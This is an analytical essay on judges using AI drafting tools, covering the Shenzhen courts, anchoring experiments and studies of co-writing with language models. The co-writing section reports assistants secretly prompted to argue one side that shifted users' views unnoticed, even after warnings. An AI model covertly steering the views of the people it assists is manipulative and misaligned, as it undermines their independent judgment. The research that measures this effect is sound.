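The judges who wrote first took a little over five minutes in all, so their reasons can't have been more than brief notes. A real opinion can take days, and the experiment can't show what the extra work would add.

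The two experiments support the view that writing reasons is part of deciding, at least in close cases. The first is fairly strong evidence and the second is suggestive. Neither tested the exact situation Rubin and Wald described, in which a judge has reached a result but can still abandon it while writing.

### When a model supplies the reasons

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for £40,000 of extra work. The contract required him to give written notice of any extras within 14 days, and he didn't. The judge decides to dismiss the claim for lack of notice. That reason is weak because the homeowner had twice paid for extras without notice and so may have given up the right to insist on it.

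If the judge writes the reasons, she will probably have to write a sentence about those two payments. She may find a good answer to them, or notice that the claim fails for another reason, such as a lack of proof of what the work cost. Or she may try several sentences, believe none of them, and allow the claim. She could also write something evasive, since writing the reasons herself doesn't guarantee that she will be honest.

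Now suppose she asks a model to draft reasons for dismissing the claim for lack of notice. It produces a reasonable argument that the two payments were isolated gestures of goodwill and left the notice requirement intact. But whether the payments were gestures of goodwill is a question of fact that she hadn't considered and on which perhaps no witness gave evidence. If she had written the reasons herself, she would have had to think of that explanation and ask herself whether it was true, but she can approve the model's draft just by finding nothing wrong with it.

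She might still stop at that word and go back to the transcript. A model could even help by pointing out the two payments to a tired judge who had missed them. If she asks it for the weaknesses in her ground, it could restore some of the check that writing provides, but if she asks it to justify a dismissal, it will normally produce the best available case for dismissing. As models get better at this, there will be fewer rulings for which no one can write persuasive reasons.

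Liu later tested something close to the judge's second way of working. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), the published version of his research on bias, added a study in which judges delegated the reason-writing, much as some judges do to law clerks. Delegation reinforced their biases. That is a bigger problem for limiting AI to drafting than merely losing the benefit of writing, and it makes sense if a judge who already leans one way gets back a competent argument for that side.

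Judges can justify bad rulings without help from AI. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments with Chinese judges that irrelevant factors influenced their decisions, and that judges may use various legal techniques to rationalise the biased result. Having to write the reasons is therefore an imperfect check, because a skilled judge can write a convincing justification for a bad ruling. But writing takes effort, which gives the judge some chance to notice the problem, and a model removes most of that effort.

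Courts in Shenzhen, China, already work roughly this way. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe the routine there. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. They expect this routine to last even as models improve, because the judge remains accountable. They also predict that it will amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so this prediction is plausible but unproven.

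At this scale, even a small effect is worth worrying about. According to Zheng (2026), Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three per working day and 249 more than the year before, and dozens of other Chinese cities are due to get the system. No one knows how often judges find that they can't justify a decision when they try to write the reasons, but if it happened in only one ruling in a hundred, each judge would meet about seven such rulings a year. But judges deciding three cases a day might not write careful reasons without AI either, in which case the system would displace very little deliberation.

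### Reasons that later courts follow

A draft can also change the law without changing the outcome of the case. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an appeal court's reasons bind lower courts in later cases. Oldfather points out that who won usually matters only to the parties, while the rationale affects everyone else. For example, one court may find that a defendant wasn't careless, while another finds that he was, but that the claimant's own carelessness bars the claim. The defendant wins both times, but the two rulings give later defendants different guidance. The exact wording matters too. Oldfather cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that lower courts follow the Supreme Court's wording more than its actual holding.

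Suppose the builder's case reaches an appeal court, and the judges agree that he loses for lack of notice. One draft states that the homeowner's two payments were not enough, on these facts, to give up her right to notice. Another states that payment never gives up that right unless the payer says so in writing. The second draft makes a rule for every building contract with a similar clause, but a judge who checks it against her own note, "dismissed, no notice", will find that it matches.

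This problem mostly concerns appeal courts, because trial rulings may persuade later courts but don't bind them. Appeal courts have some protection, since several judges usually have to agree on the text. Two American appeals judges, Alex Kozinski and Stephen Reinhardt, argued that a panel issuing a binding opinion must agree on its phrasing as well as its result. Under that demanding standard, the other judges would catch the overbroad rule if they read the draft with future cases in mind. Not every stray phrase will matter. The weak precedent in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment made no detectable difference.

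Reasons can influence later judges even where they have no binding force. China prohibits judges from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most judges in past surveys said precedent played at most a marginal role. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) nevertheless found in an experiment that precedent significantly influenced Chinese judges. The judges spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes, but rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

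The Shenzhen system both generates reasoning and retrieves relevant precedents, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). If it starts retrieving rulings it helped write, a judge could be shown a model's earlier wording as the reasoning of other courts, with no indication that a model wrote it.

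## How a number seen first moves a judge's decision

Restricting AI to drafting assumes that a judge who reads its draft still decides independently. This is hard to test on a judge's reasons, because judges word them differently, but fairly easy to test on the figures that rulings often contain, such as a prison term, a sum for lost wages or the percentage of blame each driver bears. If judges who happen to see a higher figure then choose higher figures themselves, something other than the case has influenced their decision.

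Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the earlier number the anchor. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes the classic demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that landed on 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for a best estimate. People who had spun 65 gave higher estimates than people who had spun 10, although they could see that the number came from a wheel.

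### Why a number might stick

Suppose a judge sentencing a burglar would choose 18 months on her own and would consider anything from 14 to 22 months defensible. She opens a template in which AI has filled in 30 months. Psychologists have several accounts of how that number could affect her decision, and these lead to different predictions about her ruling.

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment. The judge sees that 30 months is too long, works downwards, and stops as soon as the number no longer looks wrong, at 22 rather than 18. This explanation applies less well to a template that reads 20 months. She already finds that figure acceptable, so she has nothing to adjust and might well leave it in place.

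Insufficient adjustment is the most intuitive account and probably the weakest. Englich notes that it seems to matter mainly when people start from an unacceptable number they came up with themselves, whereas a template supplies the number. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* describes a strict test that found no evidence that people move in one direction away from the anchor, and recommends discarding the model in its current form.

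In another account, selective accessibility, people test an anchor before they reject it. To decide whether 30 months could be right, the judge thinks of facts that would support it: the burglar planned the break-in, he has done this before, and a child was asleep upstairs. She concludes that 30 months is too long, but when she picks her own figure, those facts come to mind more easily than the facts in his favour.

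If this is right, the figure in a draft affects the judge's reasons as well as the sentence. Deleting the figure later wouldn't help much, because the judge would still remember the case in a way that fits it. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found some direct support for this explanation in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high sentencing demand than for those who had seen a low one.

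According to scale distortion theory, the anchor changes what the numbers mean to the judge. She thinks the burglary is moderately serious both before and after reading the template, but 18 months sounds lenient next to 30, so she now expresses "moderately serious" as 22 months. Writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers who run experiments on judges compare this with an adult who looks small beside an elephant and large beside a cat. If the theory is right, the anchor should change the figure but not the written reasons. A proposed prison term also shouldn't affect a fine, which is on a different scale.

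Nobody has settled which account is right for judges. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 review of the legal experiments, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues concluded that the evidence favours neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion, and that no legal experiment had been designed to test scale distortion. In an older experiment with undergraduates, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found results that fit both accounts. Students who read a larger demand for compensation awarded more without thinking the plaintiff's injuries were any worse, as scale distortion predicts. They also thought it more likely that the defendant had caused the injuries, which is hard to explain unless the demand changed how they saw the facts.

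Moving towards a number seen first is not necessarily an error, though all of these accounts treat it as one. If the number comes from someone who knows how courts usually sentence, it is evidence of the usual sentence, and the judge may be learning from it. The same could be true of a number from a good AI tool. To show that a number moves judges for a bad reason, an experimenter has to use one that carries no information about the case.

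### Federal judges and a meritless motion

Several years before *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in the federal trial courts, for five common errors of judgment. One of the five was anchoring, according to Above the Law's summary of the study. All five affected the judges' decisions, although the judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the errors other than anchoring.

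In the anchoring test, judges read about a plaintiff injured by a truck and said how much they would award him. The researchers randomly chose some of them to rule on a motion to dismiss the case before setting the award. The defendant argued that the claim fell short of $75,000, the minimum for bringing this kind of lawsuit in federal court. The claim was obviously worth far more, so the motion was meritless.

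The 50 judges who ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the 66 who did not see it, according to Buck (2008). The motion moved the average award 31% of the way from $1,249,000 to $75,000.

The typical judge may have moved less than this. The median award fell only 12%, from $1 million to $882,000, which suggests that a few very large awards in the group without the motion widened the gap between the averages. The judges who ruled on the motion had also learned that the defendant considered the claim small. That is unlikely to explain the $367,000 gap, but in a stricter test, both groups would have learned that the defendant disputed the amount, and only one would have seen the $75,000 figure.

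The same researchers, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, later tested other anchors on more than 600 trial judges in three countries. They found that legal caps on damages moved the judges' decisions, as did the order in which they heard cases, whether they expressed sentences in months or years, and an award that someone had won on a television court show.

### Demands that everyone knew were random

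The $75,000 threshold came from the law, but Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested sentencing demands that participants knew were random. In one experiment, they recruited practising German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. The participants read a realistic file about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was randomly generated and reflected no legal expertise. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

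Some participants might not have believed the number was random, so the researchers ran the experiment again with dice. Each participant rolled the dice, which the researchers had loaded to produce a three or a nine, and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Afterwards, 79% said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but participants who had rolled a nine still gave longer sentences than those who had rolled a three.

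People often misreport who rolled the dice. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Kahneman describes them as German judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench. In Englich's own account, they were junior lawyers with some early experience of criminal cases. The fifteen years probably come from an earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler, which they summarise in *Anchoring effect*. In that experiment, experienced trial judges considered a demand for 12 or 34 months from a computer science student.

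The table shows how much of the gap between the two demands reappeared in the sentences. The averages for the random experiment come from The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, and those for the dice experiment come from Kahneman's passage.

| Source of the demand | Who decided | Low and high demand | Average sentences | Share of the gap that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
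| Computer science student | 16 trial judges | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 36% |
| Random number | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months | About 33% |
| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | About 5 and 8 months | About 50% |

These shares are rough, because rounding the averages to whole months could make either of the last two wrong by as much as 17 percentage points.

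The small sample sizes are a bigger problem. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate that the result for the 16 trial judges is compatible with no effect, and that the result for the 39 judges and prosecutors only just rules that out. The dice experiment provides somewhat stronger evidence, but it included no experienced judges. The claim that random numbers sway experienced judges is therefore based on very few of them.

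Englich reports that experienced judges in these studies were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling much more certain of their answers. If that holds up, a judge's confidence in having ignored a draft's figure is weak evidence that the judge did so, and so is seniority.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment. The closest is a 2015 study by Andreas Glöckner and Englich that compared relevant with irrelevant anchors, and later researchers disagree about what it found. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, cite it as showing that clearly irrelevant anchors had no effect. Bystranowski and colleagues list a fairly large effect for irrelevant anchors in it, though only half as large as for relevant ones. The comparison had 44 participants, too few to settle much either way.

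### What the experiments show together

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They measured the effect of the first number with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group). If sentences for the same case typically vary by four months around their average, a *d* of 0.5 means a difference of two months between the groups' average sentences.

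| Comparison | All participants | Corrected for missing studies | Legal professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| A high anchor against a low one | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The correction adjusts for researchers being more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. It reduces the estimated effect by about a third, but Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

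Legal professionals were a little less susceptible to anchoring than lay people in both comparisons, but the differences were not statistically significant. The professional group included lawyers, arbitrators and 244 law students as well as judges. Legal training doesn't seem to remove anchoring, and nobody yet knows whether it reduces the effect.

The effect varies widely around these averages. In experiments with international arbitrators, who decide commercial disputes much as judges do, the same research team found a *d* of 1.75 for one comparison of high and low anchors and 0.03 for another. A court could not use the pooled figure to predict how far a particular number in a template would move its judges.

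Some weaker patterns in the data are relevant to AI drafts, though none is conclusive. Moderate anchors had a larger effect than very high ones (0.59 against 0.19, each compared with no anchor). The sentence a modern language model proposes will usually be believable, so if this pattern is real, better tools would produce stronger anchors. It is also unclear whether legal limits on a sentence reduce the effect, because confining people to a fixed range of answers was associated with a larger effect in one set of studies and a smaller effect in the other.

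It may also matter whether someone has to assess the anchor. In most of the German experiments, participants had to say whether the demand was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that no real court makes a judge answer this question. They also note that in an experiment where a heckler shouted what the sentence should be, the effect could disappear when participants weren't asked the question. Across all the legal studies, asking it made no difference in one comparison and a statistically insignificant difference in the other.

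This complicates the case for limiting AI to drafting. A rule requiring a judge to check every figure in an AI draft makes her ask that question, whether 30 months is too high, too low or about right. Selective accessibility predicts that asking it causes some of the anchoring. The evidence is too mixed to say that checking makes anchoring worse, but there is no good reason to assume that checking reduces it.

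*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a newer and much larger review in *Management Science*, covers anchoring in every field. Across 2,601 results, it finds an average effect of 0.825 on nearly the same scale as Cohen's *d*. The effect remains large after correction for extensive publication bias. But it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or on a different scale from the answer, when people merely come across the anchor in passing, when they have an incentive to be accurate, or when researchers try to counter anchoring.

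So the most famous finding about judges, that a roll of the dice can change the sentence they give, is also one of the least secure. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes a similarly insecure experiment, in which judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada set much higher fines for a noisy nightclub when it was called "Club 11,866" than when it was called "Club 58". The number in a club's name is incidental to the case, and the larger review suggests treating results from such numbers with suspicion.

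This matters less for AI drafts than it might seem, though. Unlike a random number or one in a nightclub's name, a figure in an AI draft is about the right case, on the right scale, and in the place where the judge's own figure will go. It therefore lacks most of the features that weaken anchoring. Courts don't resemble the dice experiment, but the experiment was useful because it ruled out the explanation that participants were sensibly learning from the number.

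### When the judge sees several numbers

In a real sentencing, the AI's figure would rarely be the only one. The prosecution and defence usually ask for different sentences, and either request might cancel out a bad suggestion from the AI.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested how two competing numbers combine. They gave 475 German law students a detailed file on a man who had seen his partner kissing another man in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. Everyone agreed that it was manslaughter, for which German law allows a very wide range of sentences. The researchers varied the sentences that the two sides demanded and the order in which students read them. They published their predictions and planned analysis in advance, and left out nine students who guessed that the study was about anchoring.

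| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89 months | 88 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 103 months | 103 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 85 months | 86 months |

When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months, or about 30% of the difference. When the defence asked for 48 months less, it fell by 17 to 18 months, or a little over a third. The order of the requests made no difference. It seems a number can influence a judge's decision even if it isn't the first one she sees, as long as she sees it before she decides.

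When the prosecution's and defence's demands were further apart, the students' average sentence stayed about the same, but their individual sentences varied more. The standard deviation rose from 14 to 31 months when the prosecution went first, and from 21 to 28 when the defence did. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the high number and others the low one, rather than each balancing the two. If so, a defendant's sentence would depend more on which judge he gets.

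Bystranowski and colleagues' review is less encouraging about counter-anchors, which are second numbers set against the first. In the studies comparing an anchor with no anchor, the main anchor's effect was 0.40 when participants also saw a counter-anchor and 0.63 when they didn't. In the studies comparing high with low anchors, the effect was larger when participants saw a counter-anchor, though that difference could easily be chance. The reviewers conclude that counter-anchors work to some extent but don't substantially reduce the main anchor's effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment deserves more weight on this point because it was larger than any single comparison in the review and had a richer case file, but its participants were students.

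Using students in place of judges is a real weakness. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 31 American federal judges and 91 elite law students and got opposite results. The judges' decisions followed sympathy rather than the law, and the students' did the reverse. The case tested legal reasoning rather than anchoring, and students and professionals look similar in the anchoring studies. Still, we can't assume that judges would balance two demands as the students did.

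Judges might also give an AI's figure more weight than either side's. They know that prosecutors and defence lawyers have an interest in the numbers they propose, and can discount them accordingly, but a court's own software represents neither side. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps the probation officer. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a study of a Californian court in which the officer's recommendation heavily influenced sentences. But officers and judges were looking at the same offenders, so they would often have agreed anyway.

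The results on several numbers also cast doubt on a distinction in the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which let a judge use AI to find the usual range of sentences but not to decide the sentence. A range consists of two numbers, and either could be an anchor. The best evidence for this comes from legal caps on damages. A cap is meant only to cut off excessive awards, but Englich reports that caps can increase awards, apparently because people treat the maximum as a starting point. In Bystranowski and colleagues' review, caps had one of the largest effects of any anchor type, at 0.99, though that figure comes from only five results. If AI gives a range of 12 to 24 months for similar burglars, a judge who would have chosen 10 may well choose 13.

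She might be right to, because an accurate range shows her what other courts do, and treating like cases alike is part of her job. Judges left to themselves are far from consistent. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes research by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett in which different judges gave widely varying sentences for identical cases, and in Englich's shoplifting case decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison. If every judge saw the same AI figure, their sentences would probably move closer together, which would be an improvement if the figure was sound. But if the figure was four months too high for some group of defendants, it would push all their sentences up, and because the sentences agreed, nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

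### From these experiments to AI drafts

In most of the experiments above with known averages, the decisions differed by roughly a third of the gap between the two anchors, though very high anchors may have less effect. At that rate, the burglar's sentence would rise from 18 months to about 22 if the template shows 30. Allowing for unpublished studies, the increase might be closer to three months than four. This is only an illustration, because none of the anchors came from an AI draft, and a number in a draft differs from a prosecutor's demand in ways that could strengthen or weaken its effect.

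Most participants were also deciding imaginary cases from short descriptions, so their decisions had no real consequences for a defendant, and the anchor was one of few numbers they saw. A longer file gives a judge more to go on, and the effect was somewhat smaller in studies with written materials of more than 1,000 words (0.43, against 0.55 for shorter ones), but the difference could be due to chance. The finding that incentives reduce anchoring also suggests that judges might be less influenced by an anchor when the sentence is real. But a judge with 40 cases on her list may give each file less attention than the participants gave these descriptions.

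The most realistic experiment doesn't settle how much an anchor affects judges' decisions. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 real judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on a full case file from an international criminal appeal. The researchers randomly gave them a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. The researchers estimated that the anchor affected decisions more than a precedent did, but the precedent's effect was barely detectable, so the anchor's effect could have been larger and still small.

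Some American courts already show judges a computer-generated score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges frequently override them. These findings are another reason for caution, because they don't fit the view that judges simply do what a machine suggests.

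But the effect of a risk score on judges is a poor guide to the effect of a proposed sentence. A judge who reads that a burglar scores 7 out of 10 still has to work out what that means in months, and an anchor tends to have less effect when it is on a different scale from the answer. A template that says "30 months" needs no conversion. A risk score is also presented as separate advice, whereas a figure in a draft is already part of the ruling and stays there unless the judge changes it.

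We can learn much less from anchoring about who wins, because whether a contract is void or a tenant must leave is a yes-or-no question, with no number between the two answers for the judge to drift towards. The experiments therefore support a fairly specific doubt about drafting limits, which is that judges who see a proposed sentence or award before choosing their own probably don't choose independently of it. They don't show that a draft dismissing a claim makes a judge more likely to dismiss it. That depends on how people respond to drafted prose.

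Some yes-or-no outcomes depend on a number, so the boundary isn't perfectly sharp. In several American states, an injured person who was more than half to blame for an accident recovers nothing. Suppose a judge who has read no draft would put an injured cyclist's share of the blame at 45%, so that he recovers 55% of his losses. If she first reads a draft that gives 65%, and her figure moves a third of the way toward it, she will put his share at about 52% and he will recover nothing.

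## How a drafted text moves the person who edits it

Drafting tools mainly supply prose, which makes up most of a ruling. After a judge reads a draft dismissing a tenant's claim, dismissal could seem more reasonable to her than it did before. Researchers have tested for this kind of influence in thousands of ordinary people writing short opinion pieces, but apparently not in judges.

### Assistants that lean one way

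In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word, ask for new ones or ignore them.

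People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some of this effect was probably due to laziness, because the fastest writers followed the model most. But the assistants also changed people's answers in a later survey. Of those who used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (*d* of 0.22 and 0.19), roughly a third of the average effect of an anchor in the legal experiments.

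Few people noticed. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model, and 30% of those who didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran two further experiments with newer models. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant's suggestions favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words, though they were presumably the most inclined to disagree.

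A third group in that experiment read the model's arguments as a list, then wrote without an assistant. The list influenced them less than the assistant influenced its users. Both presented arguments for the same side, so part of the assistant's influence seems to have come from people encountering the arguments while writing rather than from the arguments' merits. But people may also have just skimmed the list.

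The second experiment is the better one, because the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who used the assistant moved towards the position in its text, while the control group's views did not change.

The researchers warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who used the assistants still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These results are discouraging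 for rules, such as the EU's AI Act, that rely on users staying aware of automation bias, although training involves much more than an on-screen warning. The researchers did not measure whether the shifts lasted.

### Reading instead of thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They had 19 people write with a slanted AI assistant, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Once suggestions appeared, people largely stopped working out what they wanted to say and began checking whether they agreed with the suggested text. One complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

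Many writers checked suggestions leniently, keeping one if it broadly matched their view or merely didn't contradict it. One who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another agreed with the assistant's conclusion but would probably have given a different reason for it. Both felt in control, as nearly everyone did, because they could always change the text later. The judge in the builder's case is in a similar position when she reads that the two payments were gestures of goodwill and finds nothing wrong with the sentence.

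Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions and found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even in their own words. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the logs come from the 2023 experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results, and because a model that continues a writer's text will naturally suggest topics the writer has already raised.

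### When the writer already has a view

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. For a judge, that would mean deciding the case before using AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated how far they agreed with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph, all without help. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

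Writers edited the AI version of their paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of the writers who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5 points) in the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme.

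How much the AI changed readers' impressions of a writer depended on the material the model was given. For each kind of material, the table shows the average change across 20 of the qualities that readers rated, along with the most similar use by a judge.

| What the model received | Average change, out of 100 | Nearest judicial use |
|---|---|---|
| Only a number showing how far the writer agreed | 10.5 | Dictated outcome, no reasons |
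| The writer's reasons as bullet points | 10.2 | Dictated outcome with reasons |
| The writer's paragraph, to improve | 6.0 | Polishing |
| The writer's paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 | Polishing |

Supplying the reasons made almost no difference. This casts doubt on the idea that a judge keeps control of a ruling by dictating the outcome and a few main grounds. These writers were also better prepared than such a judge would be, because they had all written their own full version first.

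Telling writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme didn't lead them to edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the text, not whether writers changed their minds. But the text of a ruling matters even if the judge's mind doesn't change. A judge who thinks a claimant has only just proved her case may sign a draft that makes the case look strong, and the losing party may then decide not to appeal.

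AI doesn't always make opinions sound stronger. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of a model increased the share of essays taking no side by 68.9%. The results may differ because Röttger's writers gave the model a position to argue, but the inconsistency means a court couldn't correct for AI simply by toning down every draft.

### Doctors who edit drafted replies

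Doctors who answer patients' messages are a closer parallel to judges than people writing about fracking. They are experts, they are responsible for what they send, and some hospital systems now give them an AI draft to edit. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists replied to realistic but invented messages without help, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. The doctors didn't know where the drafts came from, so deference to AI can't explain any influence the drafts had on them.

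The doctors' unaided replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. In content, the edited replies differed sharply from the unaided ones but not detectably from the drafts. The drafts were more likely than the unaided replies to explain things and suggest what patients could do for themselves, and less likely to tell them to come in. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors' agreement on what a reply should contain rose from 0.10 unaided to 0.52 with drafts. Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment rather than using the model to express their own.

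That reading goes slightly beyond the data. The doctors' task was to produce an acceptable reply, not the one they would have written, and a busy doctor's 34 words may leave out advice she would endorse. Much of the extra material was probably good for patients. Yet in about 7% of their assessments, the doctors thought an unedited draft could cause severe harm, usually because it got the urgency of the problem wrong. The drafts therefore supplied judgments about urgency as well as style.

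Doctors with real patients seem more independent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in live trials used the drafts, and that nearly every draft needed editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 real replies, with examples of physicians keeping a draft's pleasantries and changing its substance. But *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians at one hospital used the draft as a starting point 58% of the time, and that physicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words.

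These results fit together if doctors discard the drafts they disagree with and keep the rest nearly whole. The specialists in the simulation had to start from the draft, but doctors in a hospital can write their own 34 words. A judge can't replace a 12-page draft as easily. The hospital studies also found that drafts saved little or no time overall, because reading them took longer, so careful editing may use up much of the time AI was supposed to save courts.

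Training seems to make people edit more. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers with doctorates made substantially more changes to AI-written abstracts than other authors did. Experience with AI made no detectable difference. In the same experiment, people edited a text less when they thought it read well, and they found the AI abstracts more readable than the human ones. Judges' experience of writing rulings should therefore lead them to edit more, but better prose from the model will reduce that effect.

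### Summaries

A slanted summary is harder to resist than a slanted draft, because the judge may never see what it leaves out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) offers a way to measure the slant. In the study, models summarised Swiss court rulings for different readers, such as a judge, a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. Three people with Swiss legal training assessed how well a sample of the summaries covered the key facts and legal reasoning, and whether each one favoured a particular side. A court could run the same check on a tool before buying it.

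Summaries may not help much. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI summaries or AI highlighting of legal complaints. Highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the paper's own randomised trial, which used debt cases that the defendant had not contested, reviewers worked faster and more accurately with a tool that highlighted and cited the relevant passages. Highlighting also selects passages, but it leaves the rest of the document in front of the reader.

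Both experiments measured speed and quality, but not whether a summary's slant influenced readers' decisions. The closest evidence from real judges comes from a randomised trial in Ireland, where judges were meaningfully more likely to cite a Supreme Court decision if it had a Wikipedia article. Short summaries of uncertain origin therefore affected which precedents judges cited in their rulings, though not necessarily who won.

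### Which way a draft would lean

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in the opinion experiments. A court's tool shouldn't be biased on purpose, but it may still have leanings. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

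GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later work has found the same pattern. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that in a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied, AI models followed the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges disagreed and sometimes erred. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) estimates that emotional framing moved models about a hundredth as much as it typically moves people. Its cases concerned loans, medical triage and academic appeals rather than law, and its human figures come from other studies, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

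If drafts influence judges, they would probably lead them to follow the rules more and their sympathies less. Many lawyers would call that an improvement. Posner is less sure, because law students decide in the same rigid way. He asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He thinks that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

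Models are not always detached. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave them different juror profiles and found that their first impressions persisted, and that ideology or affinity with the defendant drove their decisions. Those models were imitating particular people, so the findings are a poor guide to what models would draft for a court.

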